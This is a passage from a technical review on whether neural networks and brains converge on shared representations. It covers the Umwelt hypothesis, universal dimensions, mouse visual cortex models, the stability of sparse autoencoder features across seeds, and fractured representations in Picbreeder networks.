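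Bosch and colleagues call the view they oppose Universality. The name is a little confusing, because the universality hypothesis defined earlier covers only systems with similar inputs and tasks, and almost everyone in this dispute could accept that hypothesis. The disputed claim is stronger, and "single-optimum view" is a clearer name for it. Its best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

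### Where the two views differ

The single-optimum view treats a representation as a model of a world that has its own structure. It holds that an accurate model is useful for almost any purpose, so systems with different purposes should still arrive at the same one. On the Umwelt view, a representation only has to be useful to its owner. A tiger needs to know where its prey is, but it doesn't need to simulate every particle. Accuracy also takes brain capacity. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that a brain would have to be about ten times as large to see the whole visual field as sharply as its centre.

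| | Single-optimum view | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why systems match | They model the same world | Their niches overlap |
| What the differences are | Noise or incomplete learning | Often adaptations |
| Effect of more data and capacity | Differences shrink | Many differences remain |
| Two systems in the same unusual niche | Share only what all good systems share | Share extra features |

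The last row suggests an experiment. Train two networks separately to find flowers in ultraviolet images, and train others on different images and tasks. Record the activity $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the two flower networks, predict each from the other-niche networks, and subtract the predictions:

$$e_1 = x_1-\hat{x}_1, \qquad e_2 = x_2-\hat{x}_2$$

If the leftovers are noise, $e_1$ should not predict $e_2$ on new images. If they reflect the niche, it should.

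If the result is positive, the experiment still needs to remove the leftover activity and test whether the network gets worse at finding flowers. It would make sense to call the difference adaptive only if it does. This test is needed because two networks that stop learning at the same point can share their mistakes. For instance, many image networks recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on shape. Bosch and colleagues correctly count this as a systematic difference, but later networks have partly closed the gap, so it could also be a common stage of incomplete learning.

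Much of the evidence that Bosch and colleagues present does not show that differences between systems are adaptations to their niches. Their examples from other species are convincing. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor to our three, and Bogong moths have visual neurons tuned to the stars, and it would be strange to describe either as a failed attempt at human vision. But Bosch and colleagues also list colour blindness among the systematic differences between people, and they include differences between networks that vary only in their random starting weights. Those networks all have exactly the same niche, so their differences can't be adaptations to it.

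The hypothesis is also hard to refute as it stands. Bosch and colleagues count senses, bodies, goals, energy, data and architecture as constraints, and they allow constraints that look different on the surface to overlap "on a deeper structural level". Almost any match between two systems could then be attributed to overlapping constraints. They also accept that some features may be common to all animals, such as signs of a solid obstacle, which vision, touch and echolocation can all provide. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to say in advance which constraints two systems share and how much similarity to expect.

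### Dimensions that many networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide some of the best evidence for convergence. They split the activity of each network layer into principal components, ranked by variance, and used linear regression to predict each component, or dimension, from another network's units on held-out photographs. If $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation between predicted and actual activity for dimension $d$ and predictor network $j$, the universality score is

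$$U_d = \mathrm{median}(r_{d,1},\,r_{d,2},\,\dots,\,r_{d,m})$$

The team also computed a brain-similarity score, which measures how accurately, on average, brain scans of eight people predicted the same dimension. The scans recorded the visual cortex's responses to 872 photographs that all eight people had seen. The team had first discarded information about where in the image each unit responded, so the scores reflect what the networks detect regardless of its location.

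| What differed between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation between the two scores | After controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random seed, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all three trained groups, most dimensions scored near zero on both measures and a few scored high on both. Very few were easy to predict from the brain but absent from most other networks. Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and compared it with the visual cortex by representational similarity analysis. This reduction slightly raised the trained networks' similarity scores.

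Some of the shared dimensions capture what an image depicts, not just its edges and colours. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped images into people, food, animals and sports. Their similarity structure correlated at 0.37 with that of written captions for the same images, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks.

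The correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look. They are highest for untrained networks, so a correlation between universality and brain similarity does not indicate learning. At the top of the universality scale, however, brain similarity rises steeply in trained networks and only gently in untrained ones. A component's rank also matters, because components with more variance are easier to predict from anything. Controlling for rank lowers the first correlation from 0.61 to 0.29, so the shared variance in ranked scores drops from 37% to 8%.

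"Universal" is also a strong word for a median score. In the group with 19 architectures, each dimension has 18 predictor networks, and it gets a perfect score if ten of them predict it perfectly and the other eight not at all. Dimensions shared only by a cluster of similar networks would therefore look universal if that cluster made up a majority. Chen and Bonner say that the score is relative to the networks compared. For example, if all the networks in a group learned to count red pixels, red-pixel count would be universal in that group.

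The scores also can't reveal features that the brain has and every network lacks, because the team only predicted networks from brains, never the reverse. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, we should expect such features. Chen and Bonner don't endorse the strong form of the single-optimum view, and they accept that meaningful differences between networks may remain.

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) chose sets of sentences and images whose similarities to one another were represented alike by different networks, and sets whose similarities were represented differently. They then compared the networks with human brain responses and found a better match on the stimuli that the networks represented alike. This would be expected if networks and brains approached a common representation and each deviated from it in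 its own way, which researchers call the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. It would also be expected if some stimuli were just easier, with obvious contrasts that any reasonable system picks up. The team examined which properties distinguished the two kinds of stimuli, but those properties alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Photographs by and for people

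Bosch and colleagues reply that the networks had a human niche. People took the photographs, mostly of things people care about, and people chose the categories. Even the architectures borrow from the primate visual system. On this account, the studies have found one cluster of similar systems, which includes humans, and nobody has studied systems far outside it.

van Bree, writing on a researcher's blog, points out a difficulty with the reply. Shared data could explain why networks resemble each other, but the brain never trained on ImageNet, and the shared dimensions are the brain-like ones. This helps against the idea that the dimensions are quirks of a particular dataset. It doesn't do much against the Umwelt hypothesis, because a photograph is a record of what somebody found worth looking at. The brain and the dataset have the human world in common even if no brain has ever seen the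 dataset.

We therefore need to compare networks trained on different kinds of images. Chen and Bonner's 2024 preprint, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reports a preliminary comparison of four networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places. Across 2,758 dimensions, the ones the networks shared were again the most brain-like. Guth and Ménard, in *On the universality of neural codes in vision*, found that networks trained on different image-classification datasets learn weights with similar summary statistics. Both results suggest that the choice of photographs matters less than one might expect. But pictures of faces and places still come from human surroundings, at human eye height and in three colour channels. A fair test would include ultraviolet images or the echoes a bat hears. The large comparison in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations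 Across Vision Models* examines whether data, task or architecture matters most, but it too concerns models of human-style object vision.

Experience can also differ within a species. People who learn to read develop a cortical region that responds to written words, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one that responds to Pokémon characters. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) compared 394 twins and found that what their cortex represented was less heritable than its layout and was sensitive to the environment they grew up in. A common upbringing might therefore explain some of the similarity between people's representations, which is a problem for anyone who treats the human brain as a single fixed target.

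### Networks that fit a mouse

If niche matters, the network that best matches a mouse should differ from the one that best matches a monkey. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, tested this with electrode recordings from the visual cortex of mice viewing natural scenes. They fitted a linear map from each network to the neurons on half of the images and tested it on the other half. The ceiling was how well the neurons of other mice predicted the same neurons.

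Earlier attempts used VGG16, a deep network trained to sort images of 224 × 224 pixels into ImageNet's categories, and reached 56% of the ceiling. The best new model reached 90%. It consists of the first four layers of AlexNet, a much shallower network, and the team trained it on small, unlabeled images. The fits below are noise-corrected correlations, written as percentages.

| Network | Image width | Training | Fit to mouse neurons |
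|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 224 pixels | Labels | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | 64 pixels | Labels | 33.2% |
| VGG16 | 64 pixels | No labels | 37.8% |
| AlexNet | 64 pixels | No labels | 41.3% |
| Four-layer network | 64 pixels | None at all | 32.8% |

Taking the steps in this order, smaller images add about 7 points, dropping the labels adds nearly 5, and the shallower network adds 3.5. The choice of 64 pixels has a basis in the animal. A mouse can resolve at most about 0.5 cycles per degree, and one cycle of a grating needs at least two pixels, so

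$$0.5\ \tfrac{\text{cycles}}{\text{degree}} \times 2\ \tfrac{\text{pixels}}{\text{cycle}} = 1\ \tfrac{\text{pixel}}{\text{degree}}$$

Mouse V1 covers roughly 60 to 90 degrees of the scene, which gives an image 60 to 90 pixels wide. Blurring further made the fit worse again.

The label-free task that worked best is called instance recognition. The network sees an altered copy of image $i$, say cropped or recoloured, and has to recognise which image it came from. If $v$ is its output for the copy and $v_j$ its stored output for image $j$, training minimises

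$$L = -\log\frac{e^{v\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the task separates similar images. Nobody has to tell the network what a dog is.

Classifying human categories more accurately didn't give networks a better fit. ResNet-152, trained with labels, classified 65% of ImageNet images correctly and had a fit of 37.7%. An AlexNet trained with another label-free method, SimSiam, supported only 7% accuracy but had a fit of 39.7%. In primates, by contrast, networks that classify better have tended to predict the visual cortex better, and very shallow networks do poorly. This difference suggests that the ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain depends on the species.

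Mice and primates could still share a single optimum. Low resolution and few layers are what we would expect of an incomplete learner, so the mouse could be a smaller, lower-resolution version of the same system. The training results slightly support this reading, because label-free training works better than training with labels for mice and about as well for primates, so one general-purpose task suits both animals. To rule this reading out, researchers would need to find features in the mouse that primates and their best models lack, and show that those features are useful to a mouse.

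Nayebi and colleagues began to test how useful different visual systems are to an animal, using a simulated rodent that collected rewards in a maze. Its visual system was trained on ImageNet, then kept fixed while the rodent learned to navigate. The rodent earned an average reward of 297 when the visual system had been trained without labels and 262 when it had been trained with them. They then trained networks on images from the maze, which is presumably closer to a mouse's life than ImageNet is. With or without labels, these networks fitted the real neurons worse than the ImageNet-trained networks did.

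Of the results here, that one fits the Umwelt hypothesis least well, though the maze probably explains it. Its computer-generated walls have little of the variety that a mouse sees in a field, or even in a cage, and the test images were natural scenes. The differences between scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because an untrained four-layer network already gets about 71% of the way to the ceiling, which leaves limited room for training on any task to improve the score.

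### The best code depends on noise and wiring

The single-optimum view holds only if systems that are built differently share both a world and a best representation of it. In efficient coding, the best representation of the same world can differ even between very simple systems.

Suppose two neurons report how loud a sound is. Each should fire when the loudness exceeds its threshold, but each gets it wrong 15% of the time. With different thresholds, the neurons can divide loudness into three equally likely ranges. With the same threshold, they divide it into two equally likely ranges and report the answer twice. The information they convey about the range is:

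| | Different thresholds | Same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 15% errors, next stage reads each neuron separately | 0.66 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 15% errors, next stage receives only the total | 0.56 bits | 0.60 bits |

Without errors, the total identifies the range, so it doesn't matter whether the next stage receives the neurons' outputs separately. But if errors occur, a total of one doesn't show which neuron fired, and this matters only if the two neurons signal different things. So the wiring determines which of the two arrangements is better, even when the sounds and the goal stay the same.

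In *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise*, Röth, Shao and Gjorgjieva (2021) calculated which thresholds let a population of neurons transmit the most information when noise enters at different points along the pathway. As noise increases, the best number of distinct thresholds falls at certain critical levels. At these levels, the best arrangement changes abruptly if the neurons' signals converge into a single channel, but smoothly if they stay separate. They also compared their predictions with recordings from auditory nerve fibres and found signs of efficient coding.

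Two species could therefore hear the same sounds, want the same information, and still do best with different codes. A defender of the single optimum can fairly answer that this concerns how neurons divide up a signal near the senses, while the convergence in question concerns what a system eventually knows. But that answer excludes many of the matches found in this field, including edge detectors, because they occur near the senses.

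### Do harder tasks force convergence?

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, offer a different reason to expect convergence. Easy tasks have many solutions, and each extra demand rules some of them out. Two systems of limited size that both solve a hard task should therefore differ less. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. It would explain why networks trained only to classify images come to resemble the visual cortex, since few solutions would have been available to either evolution or training.

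This informal argument has a gap, because the number of solutions does not determine how similar they are. The equation $x^2=4$ has only two solutions, which are opposites, while the condition $1.9<x<2.1$ has infinitely many that are all nearly the same.

Yamins and Nayebi try to close the gap with a proof. Their theorem about neighbouring layers, described earlier, assumes that the networks already match up to a linear map. In a further theorem, they show how such a match could spread backwards through a network. Suppose two networks match at their last layer, and each computes that layer as a sum of nonlinear units in the layer before. If no unit is redundant, there is essentially only one way to write the last layer as such a sum, so the units in the layer before must match too. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn. Exceptions require weights so finely balanced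 that choosing them at random has zero probability.

Real networks only match approximately, so there is also a version with errors. For a layer with $d$ units, the share of units that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

where $e$ is the mismatch at the last layer and $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow in going back through layer $\ell$. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the $L_\ell$ for real networks, but invented values show the difficulty. With $e=0.3$, $\theta=0.9$, $d=1000$ and every $L_\ell=2$, at least 96% of units must match one layer back and at least 42% three layers back. Five layers back the formula gives a negative number, which is no guarantee at all.

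The proof's assumptions are a bigger concern than its arithmetic. It starts from a match at the last layer, but solving the same task doesn't ensure that match, because two classifiers can choose the same label for every image while giving quite different scores to the labels they reject. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether brains and trained networks are close to minimal, and whether training avoids the exceptional weights. They argue that layers are often fairly narrow for their tasks, and that the need to save energy would push brains to avoid redundancy. Both points are plausible, but neither is a measurement, and the "mathematically inevitable" convergence they describe holds only if the assumptions do.

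They do cite one experiment, in which Huang and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks on tasks of varying difficulty. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar across seeds but their weights more different. This fits the principle, at least for what the networks compute.

However, neural systems can converge on the same features without a hard task. Olshausen and Field's program only had to describe small patches of images sparsely. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* reports that a wide range of learning rules produce receptive fields like those of simple cells from natural images, and concludes that learning them is much easier than people had thought. These receptive fields, the most famous shared feature in vision, therefore seem to depend more on the images than on any difficult task.

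The principle also gives only limited support to the single optimum, because it applies only to systems with the same hard task, which should converge. A mouse and a monkey might each face a hard task with very few solutions, and those solutions might have little in common. The mouse results look a bit like this, since networks that had mastered a harder human task were no closer to the mouse. If difficulty does narrow the options, it could make each cluster in Bosch and colleagues' picture tighter without bringing the clusters closer together.

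### What networks ignore

All the comparisons so far ask which differences between inputs a system responds to. One can also ask which differences it ignores. In colour vision, metamers are lights with different spectra that look identical to us because they excite our photoreceptors equally. Feather and colleagues (2023) built the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They took a natural image $x_0$, started from noise, and changed the noise step by step to minimise

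$$\|f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x_0)\|^2$$

where $f_\ell$ is the activity of the network's layer $\ell$. The result is an image that this layer can barely distinguish from the original. If people and the network ignore the same things, people should recognise the same object in it.

People often couldn't recognise metamers from late layers, even though the network gave them the same label as the original. This happened with both vision and hearing networks, whether or not they were trained with labels. Training on images designed to fool the network made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but didn't remove the discrepancy. A network's score on standard brain comparisons was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers.

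The networks in Chen and Bonner's study can share so much with the brain and still process images very differently because two systems can respond alike to every photograph but differently to images that no camera would produce. Bosch and colleagues mention a related result in which networks predicted brain responses to natural scenes well but failed on synthetic images.

Bosch and colleagues cite the metamers as evidence of systematic differences between networks and humans, but when people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. If the networks' blind spots came from their common niche of labelled photographs, they should have been able to recognise each other's metamers. Instead, each network seems to have picked up blind spots of its own beyond what the task required, much as in the Anna Karenina scenario. The metamers are good evidence that current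 networks haven't converged on human vision, but they offer fairly weak support for the idea that the differences are adaptive.

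## Random initialization and training path

Two runs that share an architecture, data and task but start from different seeds show how much learned features can differ by chance. This difference is a baseline for comparing different architectures, much as the difference between two mice is a baseline for comparing a mouse with a monkey.

### Units that match between training runs

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier similar to AlexNet from different random seeds. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test images correctly. The team correlated each unit in one copy with every unit in the same layer of another to find its best match. In the first layer, the correlations between matched units ranged from about 0.3 to close to 1. Among the five convolutional layers, the average match was best in the first and worst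 in the fourth.

A unit may lack a good partner even when the other copy detects the same thing. Li and colleagues suggest that one copy might cover human faces with six units and another with five, so strict pairing would match one face unit with an almost unrelated partner. They found that groups of units in different copies tended to span the same subspaces using different individual directions. But they also concluded that some rare features form in one copy and not in another.

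Language models agree on fewer single units. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They scored neuron $i$ in one copy by its excess correlation with the four others:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

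Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ in copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in one layer of that copy. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that random mixtures would also show.

The team called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a small research model from EleutherAI, and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. When a neuron had a close counterpart in one copy, it usually had one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the correlation with the most similar copy was on average only 0.105 higher than with the least similar.

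Many universal neurons have simple triggers, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. They are usually inactive and occasionally respond strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects a single feature. Most other neurons probably mix several features, so I read the 1% to 5% as a rough estimate of how many neurons represent a single feature. It is weak evidence about how many features the copies share.

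*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that these neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Disabling them made the models' predictions clearly worse.

### Small networks that do arithmetic

Clock arithmetic gives a clear picture of how chance enters. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network trained to compute $(a+b) \bmod n$ can turn the numbers into waves and score each possible answer $c$ roughly by

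$$s(c) = \sum_{k\in K}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

where $K$ is the set of frequencies the network uses. Every term reaches its maximum at the correct answer. With $n=97$ and a single frequency, however, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so several frequencies work better.

When $n$ is prime, no frequency has an advantage over the others, because multiplying every number by the same constant can turn any frequency into any other and leaves the task unchanged. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies a network learns. For $n=97$, there are 48 distinct frequencies and about 1.7 million ways to choose five of them. Two runs can learn the same algorithm with no frequencies in common.

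Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied a broader class of operations with similar algebra. They could describe the family of circuits that their networks drew on, but each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work as "mixed evidence" for universality. If *On the geometry and topology of representations* is right to dispute Zhong and colleagues' report of different circuits, the clock-arithmetic results fit weak universality, because the networks would share a strategy but differ in the details.

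### The dictionary has a seed of its own

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also start from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much this matters by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Any disagreement between the two dictionaries therefore came from the SAEs rather than the model.

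An SAE entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it switches on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. For an SAE with about 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

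These matches are too close to be chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activity, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given entry. But the threshold is not very strict, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every entry had the same 58% chance of being absent from each of the other dictionaries, only $0.58^8\approx1\%$ would be absent from all eight. Some entries are therefore far less reproducible than others.

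An unmatched entry can still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its partner in the second dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that we should not treat its entries as a complete list of the features the model uses.

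### Which entries come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry reappears. They counted two entries as a match if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%.

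The result depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry. The table shows some of the variants, all with 16,384 entries.

| SAE type | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
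| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The JumpReLU SAE reconstructs the activity almost as well as the TopK SAE with $k=64$ but has about a third as many unstable entries, so some of the instability must come from the SAE itself. More training lowered the share of unstable entries until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

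Unstable entries affect the model less than stable ones. They switch on less often (for 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable entries), so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable entries still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The two kinds also respond to different text patterns. Automatic descriptions mention substrings for 38.9% of unstable entries and 11.3% of stable ones, and mention phrases for 4.1% of unstable entries and 32.0% of stable ones.

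Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that many entries are unstable because different SAEs divide the same subspace differently. If the model's activity varies within a plane, many sets of directions can describe it, and an SAE may learn any of them. To test this, they built artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Trained SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much more consistent across SAEs than the directions within it.

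In GPT-2, too, the unstable entries span similar subspaces in different runs. But these subspaces are large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable entries. A shared subspace of that size constrains the entries far less than a plane does. The artificial data show that this mechanism can produce instability, but it is unclear how much of the instability in GPT-2 it explains.

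Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to predict, without training many SAEs, which entries will recur. Their best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between an entry and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with $k=64$, a randomly chosen stable entry was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 81.6% of the time. The same comparison gave 61.0% for how often an entry switches on and 86.9% for a combination of six such statistics.

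Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each direction. They also worried that an entry in a crowded region might pass the 0.7 threshold just because many directions were nearby. But stable entries and their matches switched on for the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations of at most 0.03. They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts to which every SAE devotes many entries, and that isolated entries may be artifacts of initialization. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

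Their check shows that the stable entries are real matches, but it doesn't settle whether the unstable entries are alternative descriptions of a shared subspace. The crowding result is harder to explain that way. Twenty features in a plane should produce crowded, unstable entries, whereas the unstable entries in Pythia-70m were mostly isolated. An SAE could avoid the crowding by using only a few entries for the plane, so this isn't a contradiction, but it suggests that instability has more than one cause. Both teams kept the data order fixed, so varying it could reduce the agreement further.

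Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the model builds each activity vector from a few "atomic" features, and prove that under suitable conditions larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Their intuition is that someone with a tiny vocabulary might invent one word for "tree by a sidewalk", but would then need a clumsy phrase for a tree alone. With a larger vocabulary, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

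Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the entries in SAEs with 4,096 entries had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less across seeds, because a small SAE's entries can persist while the extra entries in a larger SAE describe rarer patterns, which have less data to force agreement. The theory still has to explain why about 30% of the entries in the small SAEs did not persist.

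### Are language models rotated copies of each other?

A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If we rotated this vector and changed the weights to compensate, the network would compute the same outputs, apart from some complications with how it rescales the vector. The task therefore doesn't determine the vector's coordinates. Inside a layer, however, the nonlinearity ties features to particular neurons.

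McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that a random rotation accounts for most of the difference between models trained from different seeds. McCann, an independent researcher working alone, ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card and also described the work in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The experiments used a 104,000-parameter toy transformer that checks brackets and nine copies of Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards.

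McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to another copy's activity. At most points in Pythia-70m, the reconstruction was worse than simply predicting the average activity. If the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the two copies' activity on the same tokens, the best rotation from the second to the first is

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\ \|A_2 O - A_1\|_F$$

After this rotation, the same SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance.

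One of McCann's own controls weakens this seemingly strong evidence for shared features. In the toy model, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. A high score can therefore result from the rotation merely aligning the directions of greatest variance. A more direct test is whether an SAE entry switches on for the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation. The rotation helps, but much of the difference between the copies remains.

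McCann also argues that $R$ looks like a uniformly random rotation. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d=512$ this is 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. But any rotation with a small trace passes this test, including one that just moves every coordinate along by one place. That simple shift would also pass McCann's second test, which checks whether the angles of $R$'s eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle. McCann did rule out a reordering of coordinates separately. The results show that $R$ has no obvious structure, which is less than showing that it is uniformly random.

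Another result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a random rotation separates the copies. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia-70m, the decoder directions matched across copies with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. After a random rotation, the closest directions should have cosines below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and many directions stayed near their starting points. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that DeepMind initialised with a single seed. Repeating the measurement with a different seed for every SAE would show whether this explanation is correct.

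The main idea is plausible, since neither the task nor the random starting weights favour particular coordinates. If it holds, researchers would need to align two models before using one model's dictionary on the other. McCann recommends the same alignment for steering vectors, which people add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, but the forum post still lists the benefit as a prediction.

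### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also reach the same behaviour by very different routes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and wiring of the parents' networks. There was no target, and people chose whatever looked interesting.

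One result was a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew it into an equivalent one with regular layers, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look identical, and because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, the networks behave almost identically on every possible input. Each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which makes these networks' internals unusually easy to inspect.

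In the evolved network, the units show left-right symmetry from the early layers, and some correspond to the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing one weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while every single-weight change in the trained network distorted the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle the two sides of the skull, and entangled because changing one part disturbs others. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, in large models as well as small ones.

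Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to check whether the trained network contained the same tidy features as mixtures of units, and still found disorder. They also changed all the weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one describes the hidden activity. Under these changes, the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways and the trained one did not. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the networks.

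They attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetric before they looked like faces, and looked like faces before they looked like skulls, so each step could build on the last. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. In earlier work they cite, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with fixed target pictures and got networks with more units and connections than the ones that first produced those pictures. This suggests that the difference comes from training toward a fixed target rather than from gradient descent itself.

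But Picbreeder also selected for the property that researchers test by changing the weights. A network whose altered offspring were all meaningless blobs would have had few descendants, because nobody would have picked them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives much the same explanation for why the Picbreeder networks are so well organised. Gradient descent did not reward networks for producing meaningful variations when their weights were altered. A fairer comparison would include a training method that does.

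Visitors' taste could also have contributed. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no units or weights that clearly controlled a mouth or an eye. Open-ended search seems to help even without people, although this comparison covers only one skull.

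The evidence from large models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for the same sum. The model could also have a single mechanism that some inputs trigger less reliably, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Drawing a skull is also very easy for a network with thousands of weights, and under Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, easy tasks leave room for many different solutions.

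### Wiring and goals can substitute for history

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised the weights on its connections and trained it by gradient descent. With the right settings, many hidden units became symmetric, though the result was still less orderly than the original. This suggests that the training path is not decisive, because if it were, gradient descent should fail to find tidy representations whatever the wiring.

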